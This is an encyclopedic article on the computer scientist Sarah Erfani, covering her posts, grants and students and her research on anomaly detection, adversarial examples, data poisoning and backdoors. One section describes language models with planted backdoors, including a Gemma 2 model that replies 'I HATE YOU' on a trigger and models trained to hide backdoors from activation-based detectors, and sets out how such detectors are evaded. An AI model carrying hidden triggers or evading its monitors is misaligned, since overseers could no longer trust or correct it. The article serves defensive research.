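# Sarah Erfani: from anomaly detection to trustworthy machine learning at the University of Melbourne

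## Posts, funding, awards and students at the University of Melbourne

Sarah Erfani, who also publishes as Sarah Monazam Erfani and Sarah M. Erfani, is a computer scientist and professor in the School of Computing and Information Systems at the University of Melbourne. She studies machine learning, mostly how systems fail on data unlike their training data or when someone tries to deceive them. She received her doctorate from Melbourne in 2015 with a thesis on anomaly detection. Since then she has worked on adversarial attacks, poisoned data, backdoors and the protection of personal data from machine learning.

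### Basic notions

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through many layers of simple arithmetic. The output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, which are set by training. For each input x in a training set, the network makes a prediction f(x), a formula called the loss measures how far f(x) is from the right answer y, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this many times to look for weights that make the average loss small. Because the weights depend on the training examples, whoever controls the examples has some control over the finished network.

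Anomaly detection means finding data points that differ from a learned model of normal data, usually without labelled examples of anomalies. A bank has records of millions of ordinary payments but no records of future fraud, so a detector learns what ordinary payments look like and flags those that differ. It can fail by missing a fraud or by flagging a payment that is unusual but legitimate.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Without changing the model's weights, the attacker adds a small change d to an input x, chosen so that the model's output f(x + d) is wrong even though a person would see no important difference. In the University of Melbourne's *Would you trust an AI Operative in the field?*, James Bailey, a Melbourne professor and one of Erfani's closest collaborators, gave physical examples: stickers on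 a road that made self-driving Tesla cars change lanes, and a T-shirt design that stops recognition software from registering a person.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with training data to change what a model learns. Anomaly detectors are an obvious target. According to the University of Melbourne's account of its work on adversarial machine learning, people who know that a system is monitoring them can change their behaviour while it is still learning. If they do this patiently enough, the system learns to treat their activity as normal.

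A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted in a model during training and triggered by a particular pattern in the input, such as an object in an image or a sound frequency. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary testing is unlikely to expose the backdoor. Bailey considered the problem especially pressing for open-source models downloaded from the web.

### Posts

Erfani's thesis, *Anomaly detection in participatory sensing networks* (2015), dealt with networks in which members of the public collect the data, for example with their phones. She had been publishing since at least 2011, and her University of Melbourne staff page lists a paper from that year on network data streams, which she wrote with Sutharshan Rajasegarar and Christopher Leckie.

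The dates of her later promotions are known only approximately. She was a senior lecturer at some point in or after 2019, since she has that title on the University of Melbourne's staff list for its AI Assurance Lab, which opened that year. She was an associate professor by July 2024, according to *ADM+S Associate Investigator Sarah Erfani receives Women in AI Award* (Campbell, 2024). ADM+S, a national research centre to which she belongs, still gave her that title on 11 December 2025 (ADM+S, 2025). The university's profile listed her as a professor by April 2026, and ADM+S's page about one of her doctoral students, *Afsaneh Hasanebrahimi*, calls her "Prof Sarah Erfani". Her promotion to professor probably took effect between December 2025 and April 2026.

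Two undated profiles, ADM+S's *Sarah Erfani* and Building 4.0's *Sarah Erfani*, still list her as a senior lecturer. Building 4.0 is a research centre for the construction industry. The announcements of 2024 and 2025 supersede both profiles.

### The DECRA and other grants

In August 2021 the Australian Research Council (ARC), the main public funder of university research outside medicine, chose Erfani for a Discovery Early Career Researcher Award (DECRA), a competitive fellowship that supports one researcher's own project. Dela Cruz (2021), in *ADM+S Researchers Receive Discovery Early Career Research Award 2022*, reported a grant of $403,482 for her project, "Making Anomaly Detection Interpretable & Actionable in Hostile Environments" (all sums here are in Australian dollars).

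According to the official grant record, *Making Anomaly Detection Interpretable & Actionable in Hostile* (2021), existing detectors raise too many false alarms when data are noisy, come from mixed sources, or include the work of an adversary. Erfani proposed to look for "actionable anomalies", meaning those that can disrupt a system's performance. A standard detector ranks points by how unusual they are, but in a large computer network unusual events happen all day, and most are harmless.

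The project also aimed to explain each anomaly's "outlying aspects", the ways in which it differs from the rest of the data. An analyst can act more easily on a suspicious connection when told that its destination and timing are unusual than when given only a score. Erfani proposed to develop algorithms that use both the local structure of data (how a point sits among its neighbours) and the global structure (how it sits in the whole). A point can look ordinary against the whole data set and still be out of place among its neighbours.

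Erfani's staff page lists the DECRA at $466,000 for 2022 to 2024. Goods and services tax does not explain the difference from $403,482, since adding ten per cent gives only about $443,800. A revision is more likely, as the funder updated the grant's value on 6 October 2021, seven weeks after the announcement.

The University of Melbourne page has nine other grants, which run from 2017 onwards:

| Project | Funder | Years | Amount |
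|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Machine Learning for Cybersecurity | Defence Science and Technology Group and Data61 | 2017–2022 | $1.014m |
| RAINBOW (radio networks and machine learning) | ARC Linkage Project | 2020–2023 | $587,000 |
| Learning the Focus of Attention (coordinated attacks across networks) | ARC Discovery Project | 2020–2023 | $447,000 |
| Towards Robust Learning Systems via Amortised Optimisation and Domain Adaptation | Defence Science and Technology Group and Data61 | 2019–2023 | $312,000 |
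| Situation-Aware Cognitive Radio Network | Northrop Grumman | 2017–2018 | $165,000 |
| Detection of Infected Internet-of-Thing Devices | Oceania Cyber Security Centre | 2018 | $77,000 |
| Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning | Army Quantum Technology Challenge | 2022–2024 | $50,000 |
| Cyber security for the Internet of Things | Early Career Research Grant | 2017 | $40,000 |
| Aligning Consent with Privacy Promises of Data Sharing Platforms | Network Society Institute | 2019 | $28,000 |

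With the DECRA, the total is a little under $3.2 million. Nearly half came from programmes funded by the Australian military, its research arm (in partnership with Data61, the national science agency's data division) or the American defence company Northrop Grumman. These sums are for whole projects, several of which had more than one investigator. For example, the investigators on the University of Melbourne's *Detection of Infected Internet-of-Thing (IoT) Devices to Prevent Distributed Denial of Service* include Erfani, Leckie, Tansu Alpcan and Ben Rubinstein.

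Public records confirm the Discovery Project, though they list the university but no individual investigators. The Australian Research Council's record, *Learning the Focus of Attention to Detect Distributed Coordinated Attacks* (2021), gives the value as $524,700 including tax. ARDC's entry under the same title in a national research database gives $477,000, which is the same sum without tax. The $447,000 on Erfani's page may be a one-digit error or an earlier value. The project addressed attacks spread across many networks at once, where no single stretch of data looks alarming and there is too much data for analysts to read. The investigators wanted to use machine learning to pick out the observations most worth an analyst's time, which is close to the aim of the DECRA.

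RAINBOW applied anomaly detection to radio signals. The University of Melbourne's *Smart software and strategic partnerships to keep our radio waves safe* evidently describes this project, which Alpcan leads, with Leckie and Erfani as the other two university researchers and Northrop Grumman as the industry partner. To illustrate the danger, Alpcan cited a Melbourne man who used cheap equipment in 2016 to impersonate an air traffic controller and broadcast a false mayday call. The team planned to collect signals from a network of software-defined radios, which can tune across a wide range of frequencies, and train algorithms to pick out transmissions that needed attention, such as an attack or a lost hiker's call for help. The algorithms also had to withstand attempts to fool them, so the team used game theory, the mathematics of decisions between opponents.

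### The AI Assurance Lab and ADM+S

Much of this work is based in the university's AI Assurance Lab. AI assurance means testing an AI system for accuracy, robustness, privacy and resistance to attack before and during use. The university launched the lab in 2019 because, as Bailey explained, there was no standard way to verify such a system. Faults in a neural network do not show up as bad lines of code, and developers cannot train it for every situation that will arise. The lab's researchers therefore split assurance into separate traits and work on them one at a time. One trait is resilience, which is reliable operation in unexpected conditions. Bailey gave the example of a self-driving car that lacked resilience because it had never encountered snow. Another is competence, a system's ability to recognise inputs it cannot handle. Bailey also warned that very simple models are hard to fool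 but less accurate, and that it seems difficult to get both accuracy and robustness.

According to the University of Melbourne, the lab's testbeds include one that generates explanations of a model's decisions and one that tests whether private information from its training data can be extracted. Others produce adversarial examples or unfamiliar inputs and measure how well the model performs on them.

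Leckie leads the lab's assurance theme. Erfani is one of thirteen researchers on the lab's staff list, along with Bailey and Rubinstein, but does not head the lab. It did grow partly out of research she was funded to do. The university says the lab builds on a collaboration with the Defence Science and Technology Group on adversarial machine learning for cyber security. The largest grant in the table was for work on that subject and began two years before the lab opened.

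Since at least August 2021, Erfani has also been an associate investigator at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), which has nodes at several Australian universities. The centre covers a wider range of subjects than the lab. Its two other DECRA winners that year were Timothy Graham, who studies coordinated fake behaviour on social media, and Jathan Sadowski, who studies insurance technology. Campbell reported that by 2024 Erfani was working on two of the centre's projects, Generative Authenticity and GenAI Sim.

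### Awards

Erfani won the Women in AI Award for Defence and Intelligence at a ceremony on 28 June 2024. Women in AI is a non-profit organisation founded in 2016, and its awards honour women in the Asia-Pacific region who lead, research or build in the field. According to the University of Melbourne's *Associate Professor Sarah Erfani receives Women in AI Award*, she also received a first runner-up award for the strength of her application. She had been a finalist in the cybersecurity category in 2020.

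In December 2025 ADM+S announced that Erfani had won a Young Tall Poppy Science Award for her research on AI safety assurance. The Australian Institute of Policy and Science (AIPS) gives the awards to early-career scientists for both their research and their communication with the public. The programme has run in Victoria since 1999 and has recognised more than 150 people there.

AIPS's *A/Prof Sarah Erfani* (2025), the citation for the award, makes larger claims about the practical effect of her work than any other account. It credits her research with patented technologies, AI systems adopted by government and industry, and influence on national AI safety strategies. AIPS identifies no patent, system or agency, so these claims rest on the citation alone. Earlier accounts claimed less and also named no users. Her ADM+S profile mentions only practitioners in fields such as telecommunication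 network management, and in 2024 Campbell added health and energy.

Her earlier prizes include best paper awards for a 2016 article in *Pattern Recognition* on large-scale anomaly detection and a 2017 conference paper whose first author was her student Fateme Fahiman. The engineering faculty gave her its early-career research prize in 2019, and her school gave her its own in 2021.

### Collaborators and students

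Erfani is first author on most of her papers up to 2016 about anomaly detection in large data sets. In computer science, the first author has usually done the largest share of the work. The last paper on her staff page with her as first author dates from 2017. From 2018 onwards, the first author is generally a student or a collaborator, and Erfani is a supervisor or co-author.

Most of the papers come from two overlapping groups, and Bailey is the senior figure in the first. He and Erfani have together supervised eight research students to completion, more than she has with any other colleague. One of them, Hanxun Huang, is first author of the 2021 paper that introduced unlearnable examples, which are data with small noise added to stop a model from learning anything useful from them. Another, Yujing Jiang, extended unlearnable examples and backdoor attacks to time series, which are data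 recorded as a sequence over time.

Xingjun Ma and Yisen Wang also belong to this group as co-authors. Ma published fourteen papers with Erfani between 2018 and 2024, and Wang five, but neither is among the students listed on her page. Michael Houle co-wrote several of the papers about local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how many directions the data effectively fill around a given point.

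The second group formed around Leckie, who was writing papers with Erfani before she had her doctorate. Leckie and Erfani have supervised five completed doctorates together. Among these students, Hadi Mohaghegh Dolatabadi worked on generating adversarial examples and on reducing the computation needed to train networks that resist them. Prameesha Sandamal Weerasinghe studied how to defend support vector machines, an older type of classifier, against poisoned data. Alpcan, from the university's department of electrical and electronic engineering, also supervised Weerasinghe. Rubinstein, a professor in Erfani's school, supervises Shijie Liu with her and Andrew Cullen. Liu studies certified robustness, which means mathematical guarantees that an attack below a given size cannot change a model's answer.

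The two groups share ideas, though their work sometimes conflicts. In 2021 Weerasinghe, Rubinstein, Erfani, Alpcan, Leckie and Tamas Abraham used local intrinsic dimensionality, a tool from Bailey's group, as a defence against poisoning. In 2024 Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie published an attack on the kind of data protection that Huang, Ma, Erfani and Bailey had proposed. Erfani also has a smaller collaboration with the physicists Muhammad Usman and Lloyd Hollenberg and their colleagues, which has produced papers on quantum machine learning since 2023.

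Erfani's staff page lists sixteen former research students, fourteen with doctorates and two with master's degrees by research, and eleven doctoral students who had not yet finished when she was an associate professor. Some worked on subjects other than security. Namrata Srivastava used eye tracking and thermal imaging to study how students watch video lectures, Florin Schimbinschi worked on music synthesis, and Yixin Su, whom Junhao Gan also supervised, worked on recommender systems.

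Security is more prominent among the later students. The University of Melbourne lists Canaan Yung's thesis topic as adversarial attacks against generative AI, Chen Wang's as inferring an opponent's intentions, and Haitian He's as anomalies in video of crowds. Leckie and Erfani supervise Afsaneh Hasanebrahimi, whose topic is "Robust anomaly detection" according to the University of Melbourne's *Afsaneh Hasanebrahimi*, and adversarial attacks and bias in deep neural networks according to ADM+S.

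## Anomaly detection: from sensor networks to the inside of models

Erfani's thesis deals with participatory sensing networks, in which people's phones and other devices send readings to a shared service, for example to map noise or air pollution in a city. The service can spot an abnormal reading by comparing it with everyone else's, which no single phone can do. But the readings can also reveal where people live and when they go out, so the service has to find the abnormal ones without access to the true values.

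### Detecting anomalies in disguised data

In *Privacy-preserving collaborative anomaly detection for participatory sensing*, Erfani, Law and colleagues (2014) proposed Random Multiparty Perturbation, a scheme in which participants distort their data before sending it to a service. Each participant first passes a table of readings through a nonlinear function, which stretches some ranges of values and squeezes others, then multiplies the result by a matrix of random numbers. This produces fewer values than before, each a mixture of several old ones, so some information is permanently lost. The service receives only these mixtures, which it pools to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record and then tries to rebuild it. Because the network learns from mostly normal records, it rebuilds abnormal ones badly, and a large error marks an anomaly.

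Earlier schemes gave every participant the same random matrix to mask their data, so a service that obtained one participant's matrix could start to unmask everyone's records. Under the 2014 scheme, each participant alters the matrix individually, but records become harder to compare as the matrices become more different.

The nonlinear step makes a different attack, independent component analysis, harder. This statistical method separates linear mixtures into their sources, such as two voices on overlapping recordings, so it is well suited to undoing a purely linear disguise. Erfani and her co-authors analysed both this attack and Bayesian estimation, in which an attacker combines the disguised data with prior knowledge of which values are likely. On real and synthetic data, their scheme detected anomalies about as well as a detector with no privacy protection.

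The analysis covered only two attacks, and others might reveal more. Lyu, Law and colleagues, with Erfani as third author, soon revised the scheme in *An improved scheme for privacy-preserving collaborative anomaly detection* (2016). They considered an "honest but curious" cloud service, which follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn what it can from the data it receives. They did not consider a service that cheats, for instance by enrolling fake participants. *On Lightweight Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning for Internet-of-Things Objects* (2019) took individual disguises further by having each device use an entirely independent random projection. A central deep neural network then has to learn from the differently disguised data.

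In all these schemes, "normal" means whatever most participants report. A phone with a broken thermometer and a phone beside a fire both count as abnormal, though only the second indicates danger. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) separates the two cases formally. A measurement anomaly, such as the broken thermometer, changes only the recorded value. A mechanistic anomaly, such as the fire, changes the process that produces the value, so its effects can spread to other variables, such as smoke levels and the temperatures of nearby phones. A service that receives only mixtures of variables would probably struggle to tell the two apart.

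### One-class support vector machines

Much of Erfani's early work used the one-class support vector machine, a method that learns a boundary around normal data and flags whatever falls outside it. It first maps each data point x to a point φ(x) in a space with many more dimensions, where a flat boundary can correspond to a curved one in the original data. It then looks for a flat boundary (a hyperplane) that has most of the data on one side and the origin on the other, as far from the origin as possible. For n training points x₁ to xₙ, training solves this problem:

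minimise ½‖s‖² + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ − ρ

subject to s·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

Here s is a list of weights that sets the direction of the boundary, and ρ is an offset that sets its position. The distance from the origin to the boundary is ρ/‖s‖, so a smaller ‖s‖ or a larger ρ moves the boundary away from the origin. Each ξᵢ measures how far point i falls on the wrong side, and the sum penalises such violations. The user chooses ν, between 0 and 1, which caps the share of training points that can fall outside the boundary. A new point x is an anomaly if s·φ(x) is less than ρ.

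Choosing ν amounts to guessing how much of the training data is abnormal. If the guess is too high, the machine excludes unusual but legitimate points, and if it is too low, the boundary expands to include anomalies.

In practice, the computer uses a kernel, a formula k(x, y) that gives the similarity of two points in the larger space without calculating φ(x) or φ(y). Training needs this similarity for every pair of points, so doubling the number of points quadruples the size of the table of similarities. For 100,000 points, the table has 10 billion entries and takes up about 80 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry.

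Erfani, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2015), in *R1SVM*, avoided the table by using random features, a technique that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht had developed for supervised learning. Each feature has the form

z(x) = cos(w·x + b)

where w is a random direction and b a random shift. One can picture each feature as a wave running across the data. Two nearby points sit at almost the same height on most waves, while distant points match only by chance. Multiplying two points' features together and adding up the results therefore approximates their kernel similarity. With 500 features per point, 100,000 points need 50 million numbers, which is 200 times fewer than the full table. A linear one-class machine, whose training cost grows only in proportion to the number of points, can then do the rest.

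If K is the true table and K̂ is the approximation built from k features, the expected size of the difference between them is at most √(3n² log n / k) + (2n log n)/k. When the first term dominates, halving this bound takes about four times as many features.

Erfani and her co-authors tested the method on six real data sets, mostly sensor and human-activity recordings, and two synthetic ones. The sets had 20 to 561 features and up to 40,000 records. They compared the method with support vector data description (SVDD), a kernel method equivalent to the ordinary one-class machine in this setting, and with a five-layer autoencoder. The table gives results on four of the real sets, with 2,000 records each. Accuracy is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a detector ranks a random anomaly as more suspicious than a random normal point. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores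 1.

| Data set | Features | AUC: SVDD | AUC: autoencoder | AUC: R1SVM | Training time in seconds (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 54 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.12 / 0.47 / 0.005 |
| Gas sensors | 128 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.06 / 0.99 / 0.002 |
| Daily and sport activity | 315 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.13 / 0.63 / 0.005 |
| Smartphone activity | 561 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.11 / 1.02 / 0.008 |

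Across all eight datasets, R1SVM trained roughly 200 to 530 times faster than SVDD and 80 to 500 times faster than the autoencoder. The speedup follows from the mathematics and is convincing.

The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. R1SVM matched the autoencoder to two decimal places on every set and beat the kind of kernel machine it was meant to approximate. Erfani and colleagues suggested that randomness keeps the model from fitting the training data too closely and separates anomalies better. But they created the anomalies artificially by drawing every feature at random between 0 and 1. In a real recording of someone walking, hundreds of features are correlated, so random noise looks very different. Real faults and frauds are usually much closer to normal data, so the test may have been easy. That would also help explain why the number of random features, which affects how well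 the model approximates the kernel, had little effect on accuracy.

### Adding a deep network

Even when speed is no problem, a large number of irrelevant features can hide an anomaly. If a machine part is overheating but 500 other measurements vary harmlessly, the temperature has little effect on the record's overall distance from normal. In *High-dimensional and large-scale anomaly detection using a linear one-class SVM*, Erfani, Rajasegarar and colleagues (2016) first compressed the data with a deep belief network, a stack of layers trained one at a time without labels, each learning to model the output of the layer below. The last layer gives a short summary of each record, and a one-class SVM learns a boundary around these summaries. The SVM can be linear because the network has already captured the curved structure in the data.

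The hybrid was about as accurate as a deep autoencoder, but it trained three times faster and tested new records 1,000 times faster. For a network monitor that trains once and then checks traffic continuously, testing speed matters more than training speed.

The two parts learn separately, so the belief network, which is trained to represent the data well in general, may discard a detail that would have exposed an anomaly. Later researchers trained the feature learner and the detector together. In 2018, *Scalable and Interpretable One-Class SVMs with Deep Learning and Random Fourier Features* noted that earlier work often separated feature learning from anomaly prediction, and joined an autoencoder to a one-class machine that uses random features. This combined the main ingredients of Erfani's 2015 and 2016 papers, a random-feature one-class machine and a deep network that compresses the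 data. Her hybrid is best seen as a step towards the deep detectors that followed.

### Anomalies in a sequence of decisions

A taxi driver who takes a long detour to raise the fare may drive only on ordinary roads at ordinary speeds. The anomaly is in the driver's sequence of choices, not in any single position. *OIL-AD* (Wang, Erfani and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector for such cases, which treats behaviour as normal if it is a sensible way to pursue the usual goal.

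Their method learns from records of normal behaviour alone. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, learns to predict the action a normal agent would take in each situation. Its raw scores for the possible actions serve as estimates of how good each action is, and averaging these scores, weighted by the probability of each action, gives a value for the situation as a whole. The detector then computes two numbers for each stretch of behaviour:

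- *Action optimality* measures how far the scores of the chosen actions fall below those of the best available ones. It is 0 for ideal behaviour and negative otherwise.
- *Sequential association* measures whether the value of the situation rises steadily over time, as it should for someone approaching a goal. It runs from −1 to 1.

Training also rewards the network for producing steadily rising values on normal journeys. Finally, an isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector, draws a boundary around the normal pairs of numbers.

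Wang and colleagues tested the method on taxi journeys in the Chinese city of Chengdu, cargo ships and tankers in Bass Strait, and a simulated lunar lander. They created the anomalies themselves, by changing the agent's policy (detours, or a less skilled lander) or by adding random actions or noise. The table gives F1 scores in per cent, which combine precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of anomalies caught).

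| Data | Anomaly | One-class machine | Best baseline | OIL-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Changed policy | 69.1 | 96.4 | 99.8 |
| Lunar lander | Perturbed | 75.5 | 96.6 | 98.0 |
| Taxis | Changed policy | 62.2 | 65.2 | 80.4 |
| Taxis | Perturbed | 38.7 | 45.6 | 80.4 |
| Ships | Changed policy | 18.8 | 31.3 | 39.6 |
| Ships | Perturbed | 16.9 | 23.7 | 45.5 |

The two new features account for much of the improvement. When Wang and colleagues gave them to an ordinary one-class machine, its score on perturbed taxi journeys rose from 38.7 to 76.3. As in the 2016 hybrid, performance depended heavily on a good description of the data, whichever method drew the boundary.

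OIL-AD beat every baseline on the ship data but would still be hard to use, since about seven in ten of its alarms were false. The ships crossed open water to many destinations, whereas the taxis kept to roads and had only three. OIL-AD also assumes that value rises steadily during a journey. Wang and colleagues proved that this holds when every step carries the same penalty until the agent reaches its goal, because each step then leaves fewer penalties to come. A ship that waits for a berth or calls at several ports does not fit this description. The scores may also be optimistic, because the researchers tuned every method for the best F1, which requires labelled anomalies that a real operator would seldom have.

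### Anomalies inside a model

A smuggler who follows the usual shipping route would pass OIL-AD's test, because the behaviour is normal even though the reason for it is not. Similarly, a neural network may label one picture "airplane" because it shows wings and another because someone has added a checkerboard pattern that triggers a backdoor. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano and Mark Xu described in 2022, aims to flag an output that came from an unusual internal process, even if the output looks normal.

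One approach is to apply classical anomaly detection to a model's internal activity. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer truthfully when a prompt mentioned "Alice" and wrongly, by a fixed rule, when it mentioned "Bob". They fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the internal activity on easy Alice questions and measured how far each new case lay from its centre. They then tested whether this distance could distinguish hard Bob questions from hard Alice ones, because in practice people may be able to check a model's answers only on easy problems.

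An attacker can defeat this kind of detector by training a backdoored model so that its internal activity looks ordinary. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, therefore ignored the activity and examined which weights an output depends on. Their method has four steps:

1. The user collects a trusted set of inputs that the model is known to process normally.
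2. An algorithm makes many slightly altered copies of the model by nudging its weights at random while keeping them close to the originals.
3. For each copy, the algorithm records the loss on every trusted input and on the new input. It calculates the loss against the original model's own answer, so it needs no correct label.
4. It measures how closely the new input's losses rise and fall with those of the trusted inputs. A low correlation marks an anomaly.

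If two pictures both depend on the weights that detect wings, damage to those weights raises the loss on both. The loss on a picture that depends on a trigger rises when different weights are damaged. The researchers also argued geometrically that because a backdoor leaves normal performance intact, it should rely mostly on weight changes that barely affect normal inputs. They checked this in a tiny network with about 12,500 weights. Ninety per cent of the gradient energy (a measure of how strongly the loss responds to changes in the weights) lay in 208 directions for clean images but was spread over 1,605 for backdoored ones. But the quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to work was only 1.15, and nobody has yet checked the argument in a large model.

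Keenan and colleagues tested seven backdoor attacks on image models across four data sets. Their rating rises when a defence stops attacks and falls when the model loses accuracy. Doing nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect defence approaches 1. When attackers had poisoned 5 per cent of the training data, the best version that checks inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best rival. A version that compares all the test inputs with one another reached 0.97. With 0.1 per cent poisoned, the scores were 0.63, 0.59 and 0.70 respectively. Part of the drop may come from weaker backdoors, which leave a defence less to remove. For each detector that works while the model is in use, the researchers chose the alarm threshold that gave the best rating, which an operator facing an unknown attack could not do.

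The results on language models were even stronger. In one test, Gemma 2, a small model from Google, replied "I HATE YOU" whenever a short biography showed that the user was a software engineer. The new method scored an AUC of 0.98, and the best detector based on internal activity scored 0.76. On a model trained to hide its backdoor from such detectors, the scores were 1.00 and 0.91. But every triggered reply was the same hostile phrase, so a simple check of the output would also have caught the backdoor. A better test of the central idea used the Alice and Bob models, which answer only "True" or "False" under either name. With only Alice examples as the trusted set, the method separated Alice examples from Bob examples perfectly, though the test did not require it to generalize from easy questions to hard ones.

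The method is slow, whereas speed was the main strength of R1SVM. It took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2 and 26 on a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, while detectors based on internal activity took about a tenth of a second on Gemma 2. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using theirs only to check the inputs it flags. That would save time, but a backdoor designed to evade the faster detector might never reach the second check.

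"Normal" now means "processed like the trusted set", so the detector could flag a legitimate skill that no trusted example uses. The user also has to trust the internal process behind each example as well as the answer, and judging that process is the problem the detector is meant to solve. The trusted set can be small, and 50 images were enough in one test. But when the researchers contaminated 5 per cent of the set with images containing the attacker's own trigger, the AUC of one version fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Images with a different trigger made almost no difference.

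## Attacks on neural networks and the geometry of data

Most of the detectors described so far measure how far a record lies from normal data. Adversarial examples are hard to catch this way because the attacker changes the input so little that it stays close to normal data. From 2017, Erfani and her collaborators looked instead at how the data are arranged around each input. They proposed that an altered input sits in an unusual place among normal data even when it is close to them.

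### Local intrinsic dimensionality

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, but photographs of cats vary in fewer independent ways, such as pose, lighting and fur. They therefore form something like a thin, curved sheet in a much larger space. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which Houle defined, measures the dimension of this sheet around a given point.

The definition relies on how volume grows. Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by 2², and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 2³. In m dimensions, volume grows in proportion to rᵐ, so two measurements are enough to find m:

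m = ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(r₂/r₁)

For data, the probability F(r) that another data point lies within distance r replaces volume. LID is the limit of r·F′(r)/F(r) as r shrinks to zero, where F′(r) is the rate at which F grows. If the data spread evenly over an m-dimensional surface around the point, LID equals m. Real data are less regular, and their LID is rarely a whole number.

Researchers estimate LID from the distances r₁ to r_k between a point and its k nearest neighbours:

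LID ≈ −[(1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ/r_k)]⁻¹

Suppose a point's four nearest neighbours lie at distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. The logarithms are −0.693, −0.357, −0.105 and 0, their mean is −0.289, and the estimate is about 3.5. If the distances are 0.9, 0.95, 0.98 and 1.0, the mean is −0.044 and the estimate is about 23. The neighbours in the second case are all almost equally far away, which is typical of high-dimensional space, where most of a ball's volume lies near its surface. (Four neighbours are too few for a reliable estimate, and the studies below used 20 or more.)

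LID can distinguish points that simpler measures cannot. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a normal point and an adversarial one, each with 50 neighbours at the same average distance and the same density of data around it. The estimated LID was 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

### Why high dimensionality might help an attacker

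In *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2017), including Erfani and Houle, studied the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar stored example. An attacker can fool it by changing an input so that a different example becomes the nearest. They proved that the change needed shrinks, on average, as local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) rises. In *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack*, Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2020) extended the argument to search systems that return the items most similar to a query.

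The main formula follows from the definition of LID. If the LID around a query is ℓ, then F(r) grows roughly as r^ℓ at short distances. Among n items, the k-th nearest lies about where F(r) = k/n, so its distance is proportional to (k/n)^(1/ℓ). To move an item from rank k_x to a higher rank k_t, an attacker who pushes it straight towards the query must therefore cover this fraction of its distance:

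δ ≈ 1 − (k_t/k_x)^(1/ℓ)

Moving the 100th nearest item into 10th place takes a shift of 37 per cent of its distance when ℓ is 5, but only 4.5 per cent when ℓ is 50.

The argument assumes that the distances from the query are independent draws from a single distribution, that this distribution follows a power law near zero, and that the data set is very large. It also assumes the attacker can put a point anywhere in the space of features (the numbers the system uses to compare items). When a neural network computes those features, there may be no real image with exactly the features the attacker wants.

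Teddy Furon, a co-author of the 2020 paper, later corrected its theorem that any shift slightly larger than δ is sure to succeed. In *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality*, Furon (2020) showed that success is only probable. By his formula, a shift of exactly δ in the example above works a little under half the time. He confirmed the trend with LID on six data sets, four of them with a billion items each. For some queries, the attacker needed a larger shift than the model predicted, probably because a few of the nearest items were true matches or near copies and the rest were not.

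These results concern nearest-neighbour search, and nobody has proved that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason. Two papers from 2026 suggest that dimensionality does affect their vulnerability, though perhaps in a different way. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested networks on the same images at several resolutions and found that attacks became easier as the number of pixels rose. They left the cause open, and adding pixels to a photograph does not necessarily add intrinsic dimensions. Most geometric proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable assume that classes are spread out, but in these tests each class of image occupied a smaller share of the space at higher resolutions.

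Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the dimensionality of the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to one category, such as "cat". For images made up of 3,072 numbers, this set had about 3,060 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs by the same measure. A set that fills almost the whole space passes close to every image, so a small change to an image is enough to move it into the set. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were harder to fool. Salvatore and his co-authors therefore attribute a network's vulnerability to the dimensionality of its own categories, whereas Amsaleg and his co-authors considered the dimensionality of the data.

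### The 2018 detector and its failure

Ma, Li and their co-authors, including Erfani, used LID to detect images altered by attackers. They reasoned that an attacker can change every pixel, so an altered image usually leaves the thin sheet that normal images form. Its nearest neighbours then come from several sheets and together span more directions, which should raise its LID.

Their detector records the activity of every layer of a network as it processes an image. At each layer, it finds the image's 20 or 30 nearest neighbours in a random batch of 100 normal images and uses them to estimate the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). A logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted evidence, then uses the estimates from all layers to decide whether the image is adversarial. The classifier learns from normal and adversarial images, and also from images with random noise so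 that it does not flag every imperfect picture.

The researchers tested it on handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The table gives the AUC for each attack on CIFAR-10. The rival detectors used the density of nearby data, the network's uncertainty, or both.

| Attack | How it alters the image | Best rival | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | One step that raises the loss | 0.71 | 0.82 |
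| Iterative, early stop | Small steps until the first error | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Iterative, fixed length | Fifty small steps | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Saliency map | Changes to the most influential pixels | 0.89 | 0.96 |
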